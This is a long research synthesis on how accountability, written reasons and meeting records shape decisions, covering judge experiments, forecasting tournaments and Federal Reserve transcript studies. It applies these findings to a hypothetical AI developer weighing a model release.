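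The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. In the simpler tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, and people accountable for their process did better than people accountable for their results. In the complex tasks, the effect of one clue depended on the others, and the advantage disappeared. Process accountability helped people work out how much each clue was worth, but it didn't change how they compared a new case with cases they remembered. Patil and colleagues report that outcome accountability was better in the complex tasks, but the original paper's summary claims only that process accountability no longer had an advantage.

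Judging the danger of an AI system is probably closer to the complex task. The ability to write attack code might do little harm on its own, as might the ability to find vulnerable computers, but a system with both could be much more dangerous than the sum of the two. Having to rate each risk separately on a form could make Marsh more careful about each one and still leave her wrong about the combination.

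The largest and longest of these experiments took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone in the main comparison had the same training. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from trained readers' ratings of how useful each written explanation was.

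The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and calculated Brier scores. They summed the squared errors for both possible answers, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 rather than 0.25.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
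| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The process group made the least accurate forecasts but wrote the most persuasive explanations. When readers changed their own forecasts, they improved them 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. Readers as a whole therefore gained more from the process group, because its explanations led more of them to change their forecasts. But someone who judged the forecasters' accuracy by how convincing they were would have ranked the three groups in the wrong order.

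The gap between individual forecasters was smaller, about 0.02, and didn't appear on questions from early in the season. People held accountable for accuracy did better than the process group only later, presumably because they were learning from their scores. Everyone else could see how the questions had turned out, but the process group got detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended.

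Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with no accountability did much worse than those who answered for accuracy, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 (lower is better). This is weaker evidence that accountability helps, because the forecasters with no accountability also had no training or feedback, and the researchers concede that the people in the two groups were not well matched. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since it made no difference among forecasters who answered for accuracy, but feedback could.

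### Writing the reasons before the verdict

Judges have long reported that a decision that seems sound in their heads sometimes "won't write". Liu (2016) tested this in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* by giving Chinese judges a case about a poor man who injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle. Under Chinese law he owed the victim's full lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Some judges had to write their reasons before deciding, and the others wrote theirs afterwards. Of the judges who wrote first, 24 out of 37 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 out of 44 who decided first. The average award was about 183,000 yuan in the first group and 138,000 yuan in the second.

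Both groups wrote reasons, so the difference must come from whether they wrote them before or after deciding. Whether the judges who wrote first decided better is less clear. A judge can justify full compensation by citing the legal rule, but sympathy for a man in a panic is harder to put into an opinion. Writing first may have pushed judges towards the answer that was easier to justify, which here was also the answer the law required.

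Liu's second experiment had a clearer standard, because it tested whether judges would ignore an irrelevant fact. In it, 145 judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond self-defence and, if so, how long her sentence should be. Half of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen cash was a bribe. Another court would deal with the bribe, and it had no bearing on whether she had acted in self-defence.

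| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Judges who wrote first were much less affected by the bribe. But waiting for a minute worked about as well, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing. The evidence is also fairly thin, with fewer than 30 judges in each cell of the table. The reduction in the gap met only a loose standard of statistical significance for writing and just missed it for waiting. The share of judges who convicted her showed no significant differences.

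Liu also checked whether writing reasons made judges ignore relevant facts too. In a theft case, some judges learned that the defendant had recently left prison for an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. Those judges added about a year to the sentence whether they decided at once or wrote reasons first. So writing reasons seems to have reduced the effect of the irrelevant fact without reducing the effect of the relevant one.

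The judges who wrote first in the bribe case were also less confident, at 64% compared with 72% for those who decided at once. A company that treats confidence as a sign of good judgment could easily mistake this for worse decision-making. In the theft case, where the extra fact was relevant, writing didn't lower confidence.

In a later experiment, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found that judges became more biased when they delegated the writing, as many judges do to law clerks. If Ward or an AI tool drafts Marsh's answer to Reyes, Marsh loses the part of the exercise that might have changed her mind. Somebody else can write up the evidence and the names, but Marsh should write the reasons herself.

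Swedish judges showed a much weaker effect. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, asked judges how far a witness's conviction for arms trafficking damaged his credibility in an assault case. Some had to list reasons for and against before answering. Among 239 professional judges, 21% of those who listed reasons held the conviction against him at least somewhat, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Seven professional judges thought it was clearly or strongly to his disadvantage, and none of them had listed reasons. Among 372 lay judges, listing reasons made essentially no difference.

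There was little bias to remove, since three quarters of the professional judges gave the conviction no weight even without the exercise. It is also debatable whether giving it some weight is a bias. The comparison was uneven, because fewer judges returned the longer questionnaire and the researchers excluded those who left the reasons blank. The judges who remained in that group were willing to write reasons and may have been more careful to begin with. Zenker and colleagues call it a pilot study, and it neither confirms nor refutes Liu's result.

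### When the writer already wants an answer

Marsh's main problem is probably that she wants to launch on Friday and may judge the evidence more generously because of it. The closest test is one of three experiments by Chen and Libgober, in which Americans decided whether to support a highway bill. The researchers told some people that the bill came from Republicans and others that the same bill came from Democrats. With no special procedure, people were about 30 percentage points more likely to support it when it came from their own party.

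Some of the 4,679 participants first had to explain their attitude to the bill in a few sentences. This made almost no difference to the effect of the party label. Others first did a simple cost-benefit calculation. They stated how much cutting half an hour from a trip was worth to them, multiplied that by 10 billion and subtracted the $15 billion cost. An answer of $2, for example, gave a net benefit of $5 billion. The calculation reduced the effect of the party label by 11 points, although nobody had to follow the result.

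Chen and Libgober suggest that people who wanted to support their party could always find a vague but plausible reason, whereas doing the calculation turned their attention to what the bill would do. The arithmetic itself may not have mattered much, since people whose answers were inconsistent also became less partisan. Perhaps it was enough to start thinking about quantities.

Written reasons did better in an experiment on scale. Most people supported a crop insurance programme about equally whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. Writing reasons increased the difference in support by 10 points, which was borderline statistically significant. The calculation increased it by 5 points, which could be chance. The remaining experiment used a problem about a disease, in which people take more risks when the outcomes are described as deaths rather than lives saved. Neither procedure did much alone,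 but together they cut the effect of the wording from 27 points to 13.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and those who had to do both exercises were more likely to give up. Including those who had chosen a policy before quitting hardly changed the results. This suggests that the free-text box for reasons may be the field in Marsh's entry 31 that protects least against wishful thinking. Her 20% forecast that testers will find a new attack is harder to write without thinking about the attacks. The forecast isn't a complete defence, because she can also choose a convenient number, and she has much more to gain from a particular answer than people in the highway experiment did.

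### How judges justify a biased decision

Written reasons can also be a poor guide to what caused a decision. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal to decide, and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the trial court's judgment differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, along with other legal and policy points, and never mentioned the facts about the defendant.

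Only 32 judges took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the precedent. But according to Spamann and Klöhn, the judges were experienced and spent 55 minutes on a real case, so their silence about the defendant is hard to attribute to carelessness. The judges wrote their reasons after deciding, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had written them first.

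People can leave sensible influences out of their written reasons, as well as improper ones, if the reader isn't supposed to see them. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role. But Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent seemed to affect judges' decisions significantly. The judges usually read precedents before statutes and spent longer on them, yet rarely mentioned them in their reasons.

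In further experiments with Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges who were influenced by something improper could justify the result by interpreting legal standards to suit it, adjusting whether a law applied, finding or denying that one thing had caused another, and drawing different conclusions from the same facts.

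Each of these has an equivalent in a release decision. Marsh could decide that attack code which needs a small repair doesn't count as "working", or that a rule about new systems doesn't cover version 2.4. She could argue that a criminal would have found the same code elsewhere, or read 3 successes in 40 attempts as a low rate. Any of these arguments might be correct, but a reader can't tell from the entry whether she believed it before she wanted to launch or found it afterwards.

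### Telling better thinking from better justification

If a company starts requiring written reasons and they become longer, clearer and more convincing, the change could reflect either better thinking or better excuses. Asking the writers whether writing helped won't show which, because the judges who decided before writing were more confident than those who didn't, so a useful test has to assess the decisions themselves.

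Liu's bribe experiment changed one irrelevant fact and compared the sentences judges gave. The theft case was just as important, because it showed that judges could still respond to a relevant fact. Without it, a procedure that made judges give every defendant the same sentence would have looked like a success. The tournament instead scored forecasts against what happened.

In a hard case, there may be no agreed right answer against which to judge a decision. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four preregistered experiments using cases in which a legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. They tested whether having to give reasons affects judges' willingness to depart from the rule, and whether a departure in one case carries over to the next. But even a large effect on rule-following would not show whether following the rule was the better decision. An AI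 developer faces the same question whenever its safety framework permits a release that its testers oppose.

A developer could run a version of the bribe experiment on its own reviewers. It could give two groups the same test results, tell only one group that a competitor launches on Monday, and ask both how likely it is that two more weeks of testing will find a new attack. The competitor's plans are a legitimate reason to hurry, but they can't affect how many attacks there are to find. If the reviewers who know about the launch give lower forecasts, commercial pressure is distorting their view of the risk. The developer could then repeat the experiment, this time having reviewers write down their reasons, and see whether the gap shrinks. The experiment would need a fair number of reviewers and several sets of results, so it is more realistic for a large company than for Marsh's.

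### From a short experiment to a release decision

Judges in the bribe experiment took between three and a half and five and a half minutes on average, depending on the procedure, while Marsh has a day. If writing helps mostly by slowing people down, it may help less when they already have time to think. They may also use that time to collect arguments for what they wanted anyway, which is hard to do in a one-minute pause.

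Most participants weren't executives, but that matters less. Chen and Libgober cite an analysis of hundreds of paired experiments on elites and ordinary people, in which only 12% of pairs found effects of different sizes and 2% found effects in opposite directions. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from ordinary biases, so it probably doesn't make the remedies useless either. But nobody in these studies was deciding whether to release something that could harm thousands of people.

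The tournament's case for judging people on accuracy is harder to apply to technology releases, because the forecasters learned from 135 resolved questions in less than a year and a developer makes far fewer major releases. A developer could still hold people accountable for both accuracy and process by scoring their forecasts of frequent events and reviewing the process behind their other judgments. In the tournament, individuals held accountable for both were about as accurate as those held accountable only for accuracy, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of the process group.

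People whose forecasts are scored may be tempted to game the scores. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers met the target by changing when they shipped goods and paid for services. Tetlock and Mellers expect that managers of intelligence analysts could similarly raise their accuracy by making more easy predictions. Someone other than Marsh should therefore choose which forecasts go into the entry.

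Release decisions also involve a group, whose members can correct each other's reasoning or copy it. Experiments on people working alone don't show which will happen, and most of them don't give the decider a boss with known opinions. Marsh knows what her investors want, and Reyes knows what Marsh wants, so neither is writing for the neutral stranger Lerner and Tetlock had in mind. An outside reviewer whose views nobody knows in advance would be closer to that reader.

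Timing is probably the easiest condition to get wrong. In an experiment, people decide at a single moment and the researcher can ask for reasons beforehand, but a company commits itself gradually. By Thursday, Lind may have promised a customer a Friday release, and the engineers may have booked the servers. Marsh could write her reasons a day before the release and still be defending a decision she made the week before. An entry is more likely to affect the choice if she opens it when someone first proposes a date.

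## What does recording a committee's discussion do to the discussion?

Committee members who know that outsiders will read their words tend to prepare and argue better, which is called the discipline effect, but they also tend to disagree less often, which is called the conformity effect. The same record can cause both. A member who knows that every word is being taken down might bring better evidence but keep a half-formed doubt to herself.

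Most of the evidence comes from a single event in 1993, when members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, learned that nearly word-for-word records of their meetings had been kept for years.

### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year to set interest rates. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve attend, along with the presidents of its twelve regional banks, and twelve of the nineteen vote. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed up the discussion and kept a copy.

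*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the Fed's archive of meeting transcripts came to light. Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about secrecy and leaks at the Fed, pressed it to be more open. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, warned Congress that members couldn't debate properly if they feared publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", and predicted "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Most members learned about the archive on a conference call on 15 October 1993. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years. It formally extended the policy to future meetings in February 1995, but members had expected this since late 1993.

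This is unusually good evidence for two reasons. The change surprised most members, and the Fed made it for reasons unrelated to the quality of their debates. The archive also includes meetings at which people thought they were speaking in private, and researchers normally have no record of such discussions to use for comparison.

### Measuring the change

The interest rate part of each meeting had two stages. First, members took turns describing the economy, after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. Then he proposed an interest rate policy and the others responded. Hansen and colleagues expected discipline to matter most in the first stage and conformity in the second, where members had a clear position to agree or disagree with.

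They first counted the words spoken in meetings from 1989 to 1997 by the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. In the policy discussion after the change, the average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers in that discussion and 53% more in the discussion of the economy. The meetings had become more scripted, with longer speeches and less back-and-forth.

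Publishing the transcripts may not explain all of this. After 1993, staff lightly edited the transcripts, which could have removed short interjections. The economy changed too, and discussion of monetary policy may have become more technical everywhere.

Hansen and colleagues studied what members talked about using a topic model, a statistical method that groups words into themes according to which ones appear together. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each speech is a mixture of topics. Suppose "price" makes up 10% of the words in an inflation topic and 1% of those in a trade topic. In a speech that is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade, the expected share of "price" is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%. The software starts with the word counts and finds topics and mixtures that fit them. The researchers chose 40 topics, then picked out those that best predicted whether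 a member would disagree with Greenspan about interest rates.

They also needed to separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed in the 1990s, so they compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them, so publication should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young, career-minded president with "a family to feed" tended to oppose the governors more gently. A change in the economy affects everyone at the same meeting, so the researchers compared each member with their own usual behaviour and with the other members present. They then asked whether the gap between newer and longer-serving members changed after October 1993.

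The table shows how much more a newer member changed than a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the committee's average before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (could be chance) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (could be chance) | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7% | 0% to +6% (clear on one of three measures) |
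| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the first discussion, newer members cited more figures and raised subjects their colleagues didn't, which looks like discipline. In the second, they cited even more figures but asked far fewer questions, covered a narrower range of topics and were slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. That looks like conformity, though the clearest sign of it is that they took less part in the debate.

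Some of these results are fragile. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant occurred. The use of numbers in the discussion of the economy again appeared to rise by about 48% more for newer members. This estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Hansen and colleagues attributed it to noise. But because it matches the estimate for the real change, that figure is weak evidence of discipline. The case for discipline depends more on other measures, such as the use of numbers in the policy discussion, which rose after the real change and fell after the imaginary one. The result for dissent stopped being statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40.

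### Did the better preparation outweigh the lost disagreement?

Discipline should make what a member says more informative, and conformity should make it less so. Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring members' influence. Their score resembles Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a page ranks higher if important pages link to it. A member scored highly if other influential members talked in the second discussion about topics that member had raised in the first. Another version of the score compared the policy discussions at consecutive meetings.

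Newer members gained influence. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience, their influence on the committee rose by 2% to 7% within a meeting and by 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, because colleagues would not have taken up more of the newer members' subjects if those members had mostly stopped saying anything useful.

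That conclusion is plausible, but conformity could also raise some of these scores. A newcomer who sticks to the committee's usual topics in one policy discussion will probably match the topics of the next one too, without having influenced anybody. The within-meeting scores are more convincing, because newer members gained influence on that measure while their topics in the first discussion were becoming less like everyone else's. But those members may have become better at predicting what the committee would discuss. Hansen and colleagues also say that their finding doesn't show that US monetary policy improved.

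### Why other studies give different answers

Before Hansen and colleagues, Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had asked the narrower question of whether members became less willing to disagree after the same event. They used a record, made by reading the transcripts, of whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate, and found that open disagreement fell after 1993.

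It matters what members said because most of the committee's disagreements don't show up in its votes. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that 22% of the recommendations members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, while only 7% of formal votes were dissents. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes this public unity to the committee's internal dynamics, above all the chair's power.

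In *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, Woolley and Gardner (2017) identified reasoned argument by words that signal a premise or a conclusion. They found that publication had no effect on how often members reasoned in this way, after allowing for other influences. The chair made a large difference, and members also reasoned more when they disagreed more often and shared the speaking time more equally.

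Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they measure different things. A member can read out a prepared speech full of "because" and "therefore", ask nobody a question and agree with the chair. Woolley and Gardner would count that speech as reasoned argument, Meade and Stasavage as a lack of dissent, and Hansen and colleagues as evidence of both discipline and conformity. Counting reasoning words also can't show whether the reasons were good.

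Meade and Stasavage compared the committee before and after 1993. When Hansen and colleagues made the same comparison using their own topic-based estimate of dissent, they found no clear change for the committee as a whole. When they used the earlier record of disagreements to compare newer and older members, the difference pointed towards conformity but could have been due to chance. The fall in disagreement may therefore be real without being concentrated among newcomers, or it may have had some other cause. These studies all examine the same committee and the same surprise, so they can't confirm one another as studies of separate committees could.

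Governors and presidents also reacted differently. Iaryczower and colleagues find that governors disagreed with the chair in 29% of cases before the change and about 10 percentage points less often afterwards. Among presidents the fall was only 2 to 4 points, depending on how the researchers adjusted for economic conditions. The split was even sharper in formal votes. According to the Cato Institute, governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of those dissents came after 1993. Their rate fell from more than five a year to one every five years, while presidents dissented nearly as often as before. Governors work in the same building as the chair, so they could also have moved their disagreements out of the recorded meeting.

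### When less disagreement is an improvement

A fall in disagreement is harmful if members are hiding what they know, but it could be helpful if they are holding back their biases. Iaryczower and colleagues try to distinguish the two using a mathematical model of the committee. In the model, the economy needs either higher or lower interest rates. Some members are experts who always know which. The rest have imperfect information and a bias towards high or low rates, and they want outsiders to think they are experts. A member who always calls for higher rates doesn't look like an expert, so publication gives that member a reason to moderate.

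The researchers fitted this model to 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. They estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, because the benefit of fewer mistakes in recessions outweighed the harm of more mistakes in booms. The main reason was that members who favoured high rates and members who favoured low rates both became less insistent on their preferences.

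Nobody knows for certain which interest rate was right at each meeting, so the model infers it partly from how closely members' recommendations agree. If members began to copy Greenspan in a way the model doesn't capture, the model could count the extra agreement as extra accuracy. The overall result also assumes the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. That is a reasonable starting point for interest rates, which the committee can change a few weeks later, but releasing a dangerous system is usually much worse than delaying a safe one. If a record made Lind less eager to sell and Reyes less insistent on testing, the decision could still get worse.

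### A simple model of speaking up

Economists explain both effects by assuming that people care about the decision and about their own reputation. In the simplest version, a member speaks against the consensus only if

g > r × w × L

where g is the expected gain to the decision from speaking, r is the chance that someone who matters to the member's career reads the remark, w is the chance that it turns out to be wrong, and L is the damage to the member's reputation if the reader sees that it was wrong.

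Suppose Reyes is considering whether to object to the release. She values the chance of changing the decision at 8 points. Her objection has a 40% chance of looking wrong later, and she would lose 50 points if a reader noticed. With an evening's work, which she counts as a loss of 3 points, she could make a narrower objection with only a 10% chance of looking wrong. For simplicity, assume the narrower objection has the same 8-point benefit. If she stays silent, she scores zero.

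| Record | Chance of an outside reader | Objects without preparing | Prepares, then objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, for the group only | 5% | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 0.25 − 3 = 4.75 |
| Sealed for five years | 30% | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 1.5 − 3 = 3.5 |
| Public the next day | 90% | 8 − 18 = −10 | 8 − 4.5 − 3 = 0.5 |

If the record is private, Reyes objects without preparing. If it is sealed or public, she prepares before objecting, which is the discipline effect. If the doubt instead occurs to her during the meeting, when she has no time to prepare, she still raises it if the record is private or sealed but keeps quiet if it is public. This is the conformity effect, and it removes the unfinished ideas that Greenspan was worried about. The example fits the pattern at the Fed, where newer members did more in the discussion they could prepare for and withdrew from the one they couldn't.

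The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If Reyes expected a 50% chance that someone would read a sealed record, an unprepared objection would be worth 8 − 10 = −2, and she would keep that to herself too.

The simple version also leaves out the penalty for silence. If the release goes badly, a reader may ask why the head of testing said nothing. Suppose she would lose 20 points for this, and there is a 60% chance that her doubt was justified. With a public record, silence would then be worth −0.9 × 0.6 × 20 = −10.8, slightly worse than the −10 for speaking up unprepared, so she objects. This is a good reason for a form like entry 31 to ask every person whether they object, since asking makes silence visible and somewhat less safe.

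Other versions of the theory predict different behaviour. People who are unsure of their ability tend to follow the group so that they won't be the only one who was wrong, while those who know their ability may exaggerate their disagreement to look clever. Members can also worry about the reputation of the committee as a whole. Competent people with the same evidence should agree fairly often, so outsiders may take disagreement as a sign that some member is incompetent, which gives members a reason to present a united front.

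### Committees in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can avoid some of the problems with the Fed evidence, because the researcher knows the right answer and can run many committees under different rules. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled a committee whose members care about their careers, then tested the main predictions on real people. Members received private information, more accurate for some than for others, then discussed it and voted under one of three levels of transparency. Most of the predictions held up. Transparency made the groups worse at combining what their members knew, both in the discussion and in the vote.

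This seems to contradict Hansen and colleagues, but the experiment gave participants their information, whereas Fed members could respond to publication by spending longer on the data between meetings. The experiment could therefore detect the harm from conformity but had little chance of detecting a benefit from preparation.

Its results therefore apply best to a meeting where all the evidence is already available and all that remains is to get everyone to say what they make of it. Reyes has finished testing by Thursday morning, so a transcript of that meeting can't make her tests more thorough. If she had known a month earlier that outsiders would read her account of the tests, she might have tried 80 attacks instead of 40.

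### The Bank of England's compromise

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee used to tape its discussions as a back-up for the people writing the minutes, then destroy the recordings. LSE's *Warsh Review* traces the change in this practice to a parliamentary hearing in March 2014, where Andrew Tyrie, chair of the Treasury Select Committee, asked why the Bank didn't publish transcripts as the Fed did. The next month, the Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review its practices, as it announced in *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014).

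Warsh had to balance four aims: sound decisions, effective communication, accountability, and a fair and accurate historical record (Jones, 2014, *BoE reduces MPC rate meetings in procedure shake-up*). A full transcript would serve accountability and the historical record well but might make the decisions worse.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee met over two days. Members usually argued freely on the first day and read out prepared statements on the second, so Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, recommended publishing transcripts of the second day only. The Bank agreed and set an eight-year delay, so the first batch was due in March 2023. The Independent reported that the Bank also decided to publish its minutes on the same day as each decision instead of two weeks later.

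Hansen and colleagues think it makes sense to publish a transcript of the second day but not the first. Members have done their thinking by the second day, so a transcript can do little to stifle it, and the prospect of publication should make them prepare their arguments more carefully. Publishing the first day's discussion would risk making the debate sterile.

The drawback is that a reader in 2023 can see what each member concluded but not how they got there. A member who changed their mind on the first day after a colleague's objection might never mention that objection on the second. The prepared statements also come after most of the argument, so they may have the same weakness as the reasons that judges write after reaching a verdict. Warsh's solution protects the debate but leaves the historical record less complete, and neither he nor the Bank could know in advance how much would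 be missing.

Warsh's views may now matter at the Fed as well. In the interview *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Ellen Meade, the economist who had studied the 1993 change with Stasavage, told Hays that she expected Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed's meetings.

### Summaries, names and delays

A summary is less threatening than a transcript because it can record an objection without the speaker's clumsy first attempt to express it. It also gives whoever writes or approves it more control over what stays in the record. The Fed studies show what happened when readers could expect a transcript as well as minutes. They don't compare the two directly, since the Fed published minutes both before and after 1993.

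A record can also report views without saying who held them. In theory this should weaken both effects, because a member whose name doesn't appear has less to fear from being wrong and less to gain from being well prepared. The committee would still have a reputation to protect, so its members might want to look united. As with the public summary of entry 31, leaving out names would do little to hide Reyes's identity in a group of four.

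The Fed's experience shows that a five-year delay in publishing transcripts is short enough to change how people talk. It is too long for the transcripts to move financial markets, so Hansen and colleagues think members were responding mainly to the effect on their careers. A longer delay should weaken that pressure, and so reduce both the discipline and the conformity. But none of these studies compares one delay with another, so they don't show whether the Bank of England's eight years is better than the Fed's five. Japan's central bank waits ten years, while the European Central Bank has published accounts of its meetings since 2015 but no transcripts.

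The Bank of England publishes a summary at once, for people who need to understand the decision, and a partial transcript much later, for people who want to judge the members. An AI developer could similarly publish a short statement of reasons on the day of a release and open a fuller record after a fixed time. The date should be set in advance, because Marsh would be tempted to keep an embarrassing record closed for longer.

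### From interest rates to a release

The Fed's lessons are hard to apply elsewhere. Its policy committee meets eight times a year and can correct most mistakes at a later meeting. Its members are also fairly hard to punish, because regional presidents have their own boards and governors serve terms of up to fourteen years. Reyes, however, works for Marsh. His opinion matters most to her career and he is already in the room, so keeping the record private does little to protect her. An outside reader might even help, because Marsh would find it harder to dismiss someone whose warning was on file.

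The difference between the Fed's two discussions probably applies better to Marsh's company. Members seem to have benefited from knowing that others would read their prepared remarks, but the same knowledge seems to have somewhat hindered open argument. The company could therefore ask Reyes, Lind and Dunne each for a short signed statement before the meeting, and keep the statements in full. It could then hold the discussion without a transcript, as long as anyone who still objected at the end wrote down their objection in their own words.

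Under this arrangement, Lind's remark about the competitor might never reach the record if he left it out of his statement, and nobody could check whether Marsh had put pressure on Reyes. A company that had already misled its regulator would have a weak case for leaving its discussions unrecorded. For other companies, a recording that an outside body holds under seal might be a reasonable compromise, though the Fed's experience suggests that people will speak more carefully even if nobody can listen to the recording for years.

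The order in which people speak may matter too. Newer Fed members conformed in the discussion that Greenspan opened with his own proposal, but not in the one where he mostly listened. The two discussions also differed in other ways, so his speaking first may not have caused the conformity. Still, Marsh could speak last, since there is no downside to doing so.

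## How do groups avoid leaving a record?

Members of a committee that keeps records may choose their words more carefully, but they can also have the important conversation elsewhere. Inquiries and courts have found groups that did this, took no notes, used messages that deleted automatically, or produced paperwork with almost no information. Not all of these people were hiding something. Some were in a hurry, following what they took to be legal advice, or obeying a law that made private discussion difficult.

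### Moving the discussion out of the meeting

The Government in the Sunshine Act, which the US Congress passed in 1976, requires federal agencies run by several commissioners to meet in public, with ten exemptions. It defines a meeting as a discussion of official business among enough members to take a decision, which on a five-member commission usually means three. Three commissioners therefore can't discuss a pending decision over lunch, but any two can. Through a series of two-person conversations, all five can exchange arguments without holding a meeting as the Act defines it.

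Commissioners can also vote without meeting. In notational voting, staff send each member a written proposal, and the members return their votes separately. The public can still find out who voted for what, but there may be no discussion to record. Members can also communicate through their aides, because the Act restricts only discussions among members. In 2005 Michael Powell and Michael Copps, a Republican and a Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission, complained to Congress that they had to communicate through written messages, staff and one-to-one meetings, which did little to encourage frank discussion.

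The Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had heard such complaints for decades. One of its committees once proposed letting agency members meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days and stopped using notational voting for "important substantive matters" (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2014). The Conference closed temporarily soon afterwards, so its full assembly never considered the proposal.

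Bull (2014), in *The Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century*, returned to the question for the reopened Administrative Conference of the United States. According to the Conference's *Government in the Sunshine Act*, officials in the new surveys had many of the old frustrations but said they could generally get their work done. The Conference settled for a milder remedy, asking agencies to describe the substantive business they dispose of outside open meetings. Outsiders can learn from such a description that a decision was made in writing, but not what two commissioners said to each other in the corridor.

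The Butler Review (2004), which examined British intelligence before the invasion of Iraq, found that a small circle of Tony Blair's ministers, officials and military officers met about 25 times between April 2002 and the start of the war. No open-meetings law had pushed them to meet outside the cabinet. The full cabinet discussed Iraq often, but mostly from unscripted oral briefings. Officials had written good papers that neither the cabinet nor its committees discussed. Butler and his colleagues thought this reduced the scope for "informed collective political judgement", because ministers outside the circle had nothing to study beforehand and so little to challenge. They did not conclude that Blair was trying to avoid a record, and the damage they described was to the decision itself rather than to the historical record.

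The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, discussed major pandemic decisions in "gold command" meetings that had no minutes. Kate Forbes, her finance secretary, said she had not been invited to the early ones.

The Sunshine Act's definition of a meeting would be useless at Marsh's company, where two people can decide on a release by phone. Each release decision should require a written entry, wherever people make it. Marsh would then have to write one for Friday's release even if the meeting never happens.

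### General Motors and the notes nobody took

In 2014 General Motors began recalling about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the switches had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths by GM's count, and that for 11 years nobody at GM had treated them as a safety problem. A compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

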